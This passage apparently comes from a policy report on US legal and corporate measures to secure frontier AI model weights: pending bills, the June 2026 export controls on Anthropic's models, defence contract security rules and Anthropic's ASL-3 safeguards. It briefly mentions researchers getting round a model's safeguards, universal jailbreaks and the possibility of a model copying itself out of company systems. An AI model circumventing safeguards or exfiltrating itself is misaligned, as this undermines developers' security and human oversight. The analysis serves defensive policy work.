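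The strongest objection is that the strength of an agency's minimum depends on the officials who set it. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump's June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for frontier developers and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Officials who prefer voluntary arrangements could meet the 180-day deadline with very weak rules. A court can order an agency to issue an overdue rule, but it would have little basis for demanding a stricter one, because the bill sets no standard of protection that the rule must meet.

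The agency may also have less expertise than the argument for delegation assumes. The bill authorises no money for writing the rules, and the agency would have to compete with laboratories for specialists, as the EU's AI Office does. Developers know most about their own systems, so their comments would probably have a strong influence on the rules. The bill's override of state law would make weak rules more harmful, because California could not respond by demanding fuller disclosure.

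Letting an agency set the minimum still looks better than disclosure alone for basic security measures, on which RAND's experts largely agreed. It would work better if Congress told the agency which attackers to plan for and let it lower the thresholds. To address state attackers, the agency would also need knowledge that the Commerce Department may not have.

### Guides and reviews from the National Security Agency

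The National Security Agency (NSA) is the obvious source of that knowledge, since it spies on foreign networks and helps defend American ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) would direct the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" of strategies for defending AI technologies from theft. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the bill on 11 June 2025 with one Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version in November 2025. In *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*, SC Media expected the guide to cover theft of weights, insider threats and espionage.

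No developer would have to follow the guide. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), the House bill authorises no new funding, gives no regulatory authority, and would probably have some bipartisan support in committee. Parts of the guide could still become binding if the Under Secretary copied them into the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements. An unclassified guide could not include everything the NSA knows, but it could list the defences worth buying without explaining why.

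The American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September 2026, would give the NSA a more direct role by making its review mandatory before a model's release, according to Mills. That would reverse the voluntary approach of the June executive order. But a review at release would come too late to protect weights during training and testing, which SB 1047 would have covered, and it could miss models that a company keeps for internal use. The review would protect weights better if the NSA inspected the developer's security as well as the model's abilities.

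In September, Senate negotiators were working on another approach, a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The duty of care could cover careless storage of weights, much as SB 1047 would have, with courts rather than an agency deciding how much protection was enough.

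None of these bills was known to have become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The House version of the NSA bill went to the Intelligence Committee, and AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* lists the Senate version as proposed but not enacted. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

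## US export controls: deciding who may hold the weights

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, but an existing federal law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, can apply to model weights. It lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive civilian technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Commerce has used these powers on frontier models twice, in January 2025 and June 2026. It abandoned the first control before anyone had to comply and lifted the second after 18 days.

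### When access counts as an export

Sending controlled weights to a server in another country is an export, but the regulations also cover some transfers that never leave the United States. If a company there releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so an engineer with a green card can work on controlled weights without a licence, while access for a colleague on a work visa may require one.

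According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, whether access to a model counts as a release depends on the type of access. Letting an employee use the weights directly is probably a release, because the weights and architecture together are the whole working model. A customer who sends questions to a chatbot never sees the weights, architecture or source code, so that access probably isn't a release. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release.

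That explanation differs from how security staff assess access. Under export law, an engineer whose account could copy the weights, but who has never opened them, has arguably received nothing. Security staff would still consider the account a serious risk because a spy could use it to copy the weights. The explanation may also reward good security. If staff can run experiments only through an interface that hides the files, as RAND's SL3 recommends, a developer could argue that its foreign employees have received no release and need no licence.

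These rules apply only to technology that the Commerce Department has decided to control. It can add an item to its public control list, which binds every company, or impose a control on one company by private letter. In January 2025 it added certain AI model weights to the list.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also created a list entry, 4E091, for model weights. According to the law firm Steptoe (2025), this would have been the first export control on weights. The entry covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same threshold as in SB 1047, but not published weights. The "E" in 4E091 classifies weights as technology, which made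 it harder to argue that they are just machine-readable code, a category the deemed-export rule excludes.

BIS justified the control by citing government assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. It also expected large benefits from the same models "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". Licence exceptions for allied destinations covered weights as well as chips (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025).

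The "secure conditions" came mainly from a data centre programme that BIS had set up in 2024 and now revised. Operators that BIS had validated could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment, provided they met conditions on physical security, cybersecurity and personnel. BIS set 15 May 2025 as the compliance date for the rule but gave operators until January 2026 to comply with three paragraphs of the conditions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes the new security requirements as rules for storing chips. They would also have helped to protect weights, because a data centre that runs a model has to hold a copy of its weights.

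This was the US government's first attempt to make frontier AI companies accept security conditions in exchange for something they wanted. But a developer that kept its weights on American servers and gave no foreign person access needed no licence and had no security conditions to meet. A laboratory in Texas with only SL1 protection could have complied fully while a foreign intelligence service copied its weights over the internet.

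On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new regulatory requirements and undermined US diplomatic relations. These reasons apply most naturally to the limits on chips, which affected many more companies and countries than the control on weights. BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS issued a policy statement and two pieces of guidance that day, all about chips.

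Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised companies in January that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate officials under Trump. The firm wrongly expected the rule to survive, but the concerns did return 17 months later in a much blunter form.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

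The letter required a licence for each export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in NewsTimes, 2026). It covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On 30 June, it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

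Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report summarised in Kim (2026), *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and found that all of them could produce the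 same demonstration. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, the government imposed the control reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

On either account, the dispute was about what people could make a running model do. Nobody had stolen the weights, and the public argument was not about how well Anthropic guarded them.

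### Did the law reach that far?

Commerce relied on two provisions, one of which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for using the second provision. But that provision names countries such as China and Russia, and the letter applied equally to Canadians.

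The larger difficulty was remote access. BIS had issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, saying that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over such use, which suggests that members thought BIS did not already have it.

Commerce could answer that heavy use of a model amounts to a release, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories use it. The Harvard essay replies that programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable form, yet the regulations don't treat sharing that form as a deemed export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier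 AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests another theory, that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help someone develop a cyberweapon. However, the letter named the models and no particular outputs.

Commerce would have had a much stronger legal position if it had controlled only the weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls weights the cleanest fit for export law. But such a control would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly affected Fable's customers, because the weights never left the servers that Anthropic used.

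Four members of the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions about the evidence, the criteria and the process (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). One was Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later. The members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before identifying an emerging technology. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on that claim.

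### From partial exemption to withdrawal

The government eased the controls in two steps.

| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to selected partners | Open to the public |
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person; Anthropic disables it for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence still needed |
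| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted; public access returns on 1 July |

The 26 June list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

The exemption of 26 June made little sense as a control on weights. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so an engineer cleared to handle the weights of one was very likely handling those of the other. Yet for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could work on Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, while still needing a licence to work on Fable. The distinction makes more sense if officials were thinking about the number of users, since Mythos went to a short list and Fable to the public.

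When Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, he cited Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, adds that Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic's own list of commitments included early government access to its most capable models, faster sharing of information about misuse, joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard for security and evaluation. That standard might eventually cover weights, but Anthropic published no promise about encryption, staff access or any other specific protection for them. The government had forced the models offline for over two weeks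 but did not publicly obtain any new controls on how Anthropic stores them.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security. It set up a clearinghouse for companies and the government to cooperate on software flaws, and called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

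The letter didn't formally breach the order, because the disclaimer limits what that section of the order authorises and Commerce relied on a 2018 statute. An earlier Just Security analysis of the order had argued that a president could not create a licensing system without a law authorising it. But the legal distinction did little to reassure developers deciding whether to take part, because the government had just shown that it could stop a release within hours.

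In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) therefore calls the result a de facto licensing system. His evidence includes GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request and opened more widely only after officials approved. He makes the argument at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), where he concedes that no single step created a licensing regime and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to the secrecy and the room for favouritism. His think tank regularly criticises Trump, but Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein also worried about the lack of published standards.

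The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether it included any provisions for developers to protect their weights.

### A rule on access is not a rule on protection

Export law regulates who may receive the weights, while SB 1047 and the EU code regulate how hard they must be to steal. A company with SL4 defences breaks export law if it lets a French researcher work directly on controlled weights without a licence. A company with weak passwords that employs only Americans does not break it, even if a foreign intelligence service is copying its weights, because the company has probably not "released" anything to the thief. The thief has committed a crime, but the licence requirement gives the company no specific duty to secure the weights against theft.

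An access rule gives some protection by reducing the number of people who can legitimately hold the weights and stopping a company from sending copies to a badly guarded site abroad. It also covers sales and partnerships that a security rule would permit. A developer with excellent defences could still send its weights to a state-owned company in a hostile country, and only an export control would prevent that.

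Commerce can also require security measures as a condition of permission, as it did for data centres in the Diffusion Rule. It could, for example, license a foreign engineer's access only if the developer keeps the weights behind an interface and requires a second person to approve any copy. Commerce could do this under existing law, and developers would have a strong reason to agree in order to get their engineers access. As a more orderly starting point than private letters, Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category on the control list that would tell all developers which technical features concern the government. However, a developer could avoid the conditions by allowing only US citizens and permanent residents to work with the weights.

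### Nationality as a test for insiders

One argument for treating foreign employees differently is that a foreign intelligence service could plant an agent among a company's job applicants. A government can also pressure its own citizens abroad by threatening relatives at home or invoking laws that oblige them to cooperate. An employer can check a passport in minutes but has no way to verify loyalty. Defenders can add that a licence requirement isn't a ban, since it lets officials with access to intelligence vet people before they receive the weights, and that the exemption of 26 June restored access for all of Anthropic's foreign staff.

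These are good reasons to look more closely at some applicants, but they don't justify the line Commerce drew in June. Pressure from Beijing is a reason to vet Chinese citizens, but it has no bearing on Britons or Canadians, whom the letter treated identically. The line also misses many people a spy agency would want, such as a recruit who has obtained permanent residency, and an agency that knows the rule can bribe an American with gambling debts.

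Export controls on weights can harm security as well as business. Rozenshtein points out that a control could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and that over time it would make foreign talent much harder to recruit. Licensing each person separately would reduce these problems, but slowly. Lawfare has described how sharing certain biological information with foreign experts in a San Francisco office can require an authorisation that takes a month or more, while laboratories rush to finish their safety tests. A developer that had to wait that long for its security engineers' licences might leave a known weakness unfixed in the meantime.

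Two safeguards from RAND's security levels, shared approval for sensitive actions and periodic integrity tests, address insider threats more directly because they apply to staff of every nationality.

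## US defence contracts: a fixed list of controls with certification

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has for years made security a condition of its contracts, as the Commerce Department could do with export licences. A company that handles sensitive military information for the department must apply a fixed list of 110 controls to the systems that hold it. In December 2025 Congress ordered the department to extend this system to AI, including model weights.

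### The list and its three tiers

The duty comes from a standard contract clause, 252.204-7012, in the Defense Department's supplement to the federal procurement rules (DFARS). Since the end of 2017, the clause has required contractors that hold "controlled unclassified information" to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171. The term covers unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects and that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or possesses. Engineering drawings for an aircraft part are a typical example.

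Most of the 110 controls are ordinary good practice, such as giving users only the access their jobs require, keeping logs and fixing known flaws. A NIST supplement, SP 800-172, adds 35 measures for information that advanced persistent threats are likely to target. It assumes such attackers will sometimes get in, so it includes measures for hunting intruders and limiting the damage they can do.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Department of War's programme for checking that contractors apply the controls. The table compares the department's current rules with the plan it was following until July 2026.

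| CMMC level | Information held | Controls | Planned check | Check in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public details of ordinary contracts | 15 | Self-assessment every year | The same |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 in SP 800-171 | Outside assessor every three years for most contractors | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | The same, in the most sensitive programmes | The 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | Government assessors every three years | Suspended |

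A contractor can pass Level 2 with some controls unfinished if it completes them within 180 days. It must also affirm its compliance every year.

The programme has moved slowly. Congress wanted a framework by 1 February 2020, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). The department issued an interim rule that September, announced a redesign in November 2021 and finished the programme rule in October 2024. The first phase, which relies on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments were due to start a year later, but the department suspended them on 13 July 2026. The Department of War said in its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), that compliance costs were forcing innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors must still apply the 110 controls.

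NIST published a new edition of the list of controls, SP 800-171, in 2024, but the department still requires the previous one, so a contractor can comply fully without adopting anything NIST has added since.

### What contractors reported and what they had done

The department has mostly relied on contractors to assess themselves, and some have reported far better security than they had. In July 2019, a year and a half after the deadline for applying the controls, the department's inspector general reported that the contractors it audited did not consistently use multi-factor authentication or strong passwords. RAND puts multi-factor authentication in SL1, its lowest security level.

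The Department of Defense scores compliance with SP 800-171 on a scale from −203 to 110. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had served it with a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the government's case.

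The law firm Freshfields describes steady settlements throughout 2025 with companies that had accepted the security terms without doing the work to comply. The Justice Department brings such cases under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses and gives whistleblowers a share. A false score can therefore cost a contractor much more than the $1 million per violation that California can seek from a developer that breaks its own framework.

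Settlements cover only the companies that prosecutors caught, so they can't establish how common the problem is. In August 2026, *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on two industry surveys that found contractors more confident of their compliance but less able to demonstrate it. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, the companies behind the surveys, sell products or services to contractors that need to comply, so they benefit from reports of a gap. But their finding fits what the inspector general and the prosecutors found.

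The obvious remedy is an independent check. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, called in-person, independent audits "a fundamental necessity" in its comments on the CMMC rule. The department struggled to find enough assessors at a price small firms could pay. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, cites a Small Business Administration estimate that third-party certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate of more than $7 billion for small businesses combined. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the programme needed thousands of assessors and had about 100.

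*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports another reason for the pause, given by Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer. She said that an assessment describes a contractor's security on one day, and that "Compliance doesn't equal security." That is a fair criticism of certificates that last three years, but it also applies to self-assessments, in which the contractor judges its own security. Davies acknowledged that assessors had asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and that it had yet to resolve this. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so depends on the programme, told the department it would support reducing duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the controls.

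The cost objection is much weaker for frontier AI. A fee of $593,800 is about 0.12 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which the state disclosure laws require a framework. The few frontier developers would also need far fewer assessors than the whole defence industry, although those assessors would need rarer skills.

### Files that have to stay in use

A developer could pass a CMMC assessment without protecting its weights. A model that a company builds with its own money for general sale is probably not controlled unclassified information, because the company did not create it for the government. The developer could apply the 110 controls to a small network holding the department's documents and keep its weights elsewhere.

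If the department did apply its lists to weights, some of the stronger measures in SP 800-172 would suit them well, but the programme's highest tier omits some of the most useful ones.

| SP 800-172 measure | What it would do for weights | In CMMC Level 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must authorise critical or sensitive operations | Stop one administrator, or a thief using that administrator's account, from exporting the files | No |
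| Only devices that the organisation owns, provides or issues may connect | Keep weights off personal laptops | Yes |
| Physical or logical isolation of systems | Separate the machines that hold weights from the office network | Yes |
| Screening staff closely and reassessing them over time | Catch an employee whose debts or loyalties change after hiring | Partly: the company must protect its systems if adverse information about someone emerges |

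The rule on authorisation by two people is the most serious omission, and the EU code of practice leaves it out as well.

Even the measures that transfer well need redesigning, because NIST wrote them for information that people read. A contractor can keep a drawing encrypted until an engineer opens it, but a model that serves the public has its weights decrypted in the memory of many processors, perhaps thousands, for as long as the service runs. SP 800-171 requires contractors to protect stored information and to encrypt it in transit unless physical safeguards protect it. It does not require confidential computing for data in use, which the EU code asks for, but only "as appropriate".

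Two-person authorisation has a similar problem. Software copies weights to new machines whenever demand rises or hardware fails, so nobody could approve every copy by hand. A workable version would require two people to approve the set of machines that may load the weights, and new approval for a copy to anywhere else.

Isolation is harder still. Many contractors save money by moving their sensitive files to a small separate network that few employees can access. A developer can do this with a model in testing, but once the model is on sale, its servers have to accept outside queries, so the developer has to control that connection without closing it.

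A large model's weights take up so much space that a tight cap on outgoing data would delay their theft by weeks, though a drawing would still get out in seconds. Neither NIST list specifically requires such a cap.

Finally, SP 800-171 is designed to keep information confidential, but an intruder may want to alter a model rather than steal it. SP 800-172 partly covers this by requiring integrity checks on important software, for example through digital signatures. A developer could sign its weights in the same way, but would have to sign them again each time it fine-tuned the model.

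### Section 1513

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets US defence policy. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI and then make contractors follow it.

The section covers any AI or machine learning system that the department acquires, and the components used to develop and deploy it. The definition lists source code, "numerical parameters (including model weights)", details of methods and algorithms, training data, and the software used to test whether the system is trustworthy. It therefore covers the weights of a commercial model, which the rules on controlled information probably don't cover. The definition has no exception for published weights, but this should matter little, because the required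 security must be proportional to the risk from theft or tampering, and people can get published weights without stealing them.

The framework must cover all relevant aspects of security, including theft or unintended exposure of systems and data, tampering by adversaries, counterfeit parts and poisoned training data in the supply chain, and continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The item on insider threats is narrow, referring to risks posed to and by the department's own workforce, although the people best placed to copy a frontier model's weights work for the developer. The list is not exhaustive, so the department can still cover developers' staff, but Congress did not clearly tell it to.

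The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest cyber attackers most, and set higher security levels for contractors responsible for more attractive targets. The strictest level must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the government systems used for purposes such as intelligence work, commanding forces and handling classified information. No other enacted American rule on weights sets such a high minimum, though exactly how high it is depends on how the department interprets "similar".

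Inspecting at that level would strain the government. One agency clears the facilities and staff of companies working on more than 90 percent of classified contracts. A Government Accountability Office review found that the agency did not have enough staff to assess those companies' security as often as the rules require, according to iQuasar's contractor newsletter *Week 1 June 2026* (2026).

The framework enters contracts the same way as the existing controls. The Secretary must amend DFARS or take similar action to require companies that develop, deploy, store or host the department's AI to follow it. In doing so, the department must weigh the security benefits against any slowing of AI development. A company could use this provision to argue against an expensive measure.

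Two other instructions could cause the rules for weights to repeat the faults of the document lists. The framework must, as far as feasible, draw on NIST's 800 series and extend existing programmes such as CMMC. Any extra requirements for the most capable systems should also suit all of the department's software, although they may contain parts designed specifically for AI. A cap on outgoing data or a rule on confidential computing would have to fit within that exception. This approach saves contractors from following separate sets of rules, and basic measures such as access control apply easily to weights. But a framework that merely assigned weights to an existing CMMC level would not address most of the ways they differ from documents.

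### What had followed by late 2026

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The Secretary only had to send Congress a progress update by 16 June 2026. As of early December, the department was not known to have published a framework or proposed a contract rule. A companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, covers the department's own AI security policy and calls for a report on threats and protective measures by 31 August 2026.

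The department suspended outside certification under CMMC four weeks after the June update was due, so the AI framework had no settled programme to extend. The task force reviewing CMMC had 60 days to report. By late October it had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). If the framework arrives before outside assessments resume, developers may at first assess their own weight security, as MORSECORP did with its controls.

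Section 6601 of the same act requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states, Lawfare reports. The guidance would be much like the "AI Security Playbook" in the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which was still pending. It isn't binding by itself, but the department could write parts of it into contracts. The department has also proposed making more companies disclose foreign ownership, control or influence, a change that iQuasar says could affect up to 37,740 contractors on unclassified work.

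The next defence act may add little on securing weights. A House Armed Services Committee draft for fiscal 2027 has sections on a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which might bring thefts of weights to the department's attention, and on a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. LawAI, a research institute, lists autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities among the subjects of that year's drafts.

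### Developers outside the contracts

Procurement rules bind only companies that choose to sell to the government. A laboratory with no defence business could ignore section 1513, even if its model would be useful to a foreign military. A laboratory that found the strictest level too expensive could stop bidding for defence contracts, which would reduce the department's influence over its security.

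The statute may also not cover some developers whose models the department uses. A "covered entity" is one that has a contract or other agreement with the department. If a cloud company or software firm holds the contract and licenses the model from its developer, the developer may have no agreement with the department. Defence contracts often require the main contractor to pass security terms down to its suppliers, so the department could address this in the contract rule.

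Crowell & Moring expects the department's buying power to influence the wider market and perhaps to create de facto standards beyond national security. This influence could be much stronger for weights than for documents. A contractor can keep military files on a separate network and leave the rest of its business unchanged, but if a developer sells the department the same model it sells to everyone else, guarding the military's copy gives little protection while a thief can take an identical one from the commercial servers. Section 1513 covers the weights of the system the department acquires, without distinguishing between copies, so the department could insist that the developer protect all of them to the same level. But the requirements must be "narrowly tailored", and a developer would probably argue that they apply only to the servers that do the department's work.

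## Company security levels tied to what a model can do

Section 1513 requires the Department of War to demand more security from contractors whose AI systems are more attractive targets, but it gives no method for identifying those systems. The leading AI companies test each model for dangerous abilities and commit to protecting it better once it crosses a threshold. Lawmakers have mostly used training computation as a proxy for danger instead, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, but a law could borrow the companies' method. Anthropic, which published its first version in September 2023, has used it the longest.

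### How a test result becomes a security requirement

A company first describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. For Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the main threshold was whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic science background make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company can't test this directly, so it sets proxy tasks, such as steps in acquiring a virus, and asks outside experts to question the model. Under its rule, Anthropic has to apply the higher level unless it has determined that the model is far enough below the threshold.

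Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to get ASL-3 protection. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on some weapons tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any earlier model. Anthropic had not decided whether the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the protections anyway and reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

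The rule worked as intended here, because uncertainty led to more protection. It helped that the protections were nearly ready, since Anthropic had decided before the launch to prepare them for its next top model. If the protections had been a year away, staff with the same inconclusive evidence would have faced much more pressure to find that the model fell short of the threshold.

### Which thieves ASL-3 is meant to stop

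The security half of ASL-3 is meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers politically motivated hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can exploit flaws nobody else knows about.

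The standard requires protection against "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without even temporary access to the systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it. The standard therefore covers theft by an office manager but not by an engineer who could reach the files. Until 14 May 2025, about a week before the launch of Claude Opus 4, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

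Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. First, the danger it had in mind required many people to have a model without working safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a prompting technique that reliably defeats the safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause this. Second, it thought too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much. The second reason is weak, because one employee could give many people such a model by publishing the weights or selling them widely.

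ASL-3 therefore falls short of RAND's SL3, which includes protection against insiders. It also falls short of the EU code, which Anthropic has signed and which requires every Security Goal to cover insider threats. Anthropic's current policy leaves such differences to separate compliance documents.

### The controls it named

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls for ASL-3 and described four in some detail:

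- Two-party control requires an employee who needs the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.
- Egress bandwidth controls cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, a measure RAND places at SL4. Anthropic called its version preliminary and experimental.
- Software allowlisting lets only approved programs run on company devices.
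- Stricter review of code changes covers the repositories that contain weights and security software.

Two-party control matters most here because the EU code's list and the Pentagon's highest certification tier both leave it out. It also restrains the engineers whom the standard excludes, so Anthropic did more than it had promised on this point.

Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, mainly to less sensitive files. This saves engineers time but gives a model a small role in protecting the company's own systems. The EU code treats a model that copies itself out of a company's systems as an insider, so its Security Goal would cover the risk of giving a model this role.

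The policy's estimate was that 5 to 10 percent of staff would need to work on security, and 5.2 percent did. Partners that host the models must have equivalent controls. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design and suggested important improvements. Anthropic still listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks, and the public can't tell from the report how many exceptions there were or whether any concerned the weights.

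### From required levels to recommendations

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times. The changes below, from the log in version 3.4 (2026), matter most for weights.

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | States ASL-3 security as an outcome, with fewer specified measures; moves full assessments from every three months to every six |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Adds a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes; drops the promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
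| May 2025 | 2.2 | Excludes insiders who can reach systems that process weights |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Rewrites the threshold for automated research |

The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic had previously promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes as a commitment to pause. Anthropic now promises less for the higher capability thresholds than it thinks safety requires.

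Anthropic will maintain ASL-3 or better for models that help people make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, it plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of misuse, but it recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". The gap between the plan and the recommendation is wide because SL4 is meant to stop most targeted attacks by states, which ASL-3 excludes.

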